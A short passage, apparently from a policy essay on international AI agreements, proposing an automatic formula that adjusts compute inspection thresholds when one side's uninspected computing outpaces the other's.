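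An AI agreement could reduce that power with an automatic formula. For example, if one side's uninspected computing exceeded the other's by more than an agreed margin, the minimum site size or the number of visits would adjust at the next review unless both sides voted against the change. The formula would still depend on honest declarations, and the parties would have to choose a measure of computing without knowing whom it would favor in five years. That uncertainty might help them agree, since a government that now expects to rent much of its computing abroad may be the largest host a few years later.
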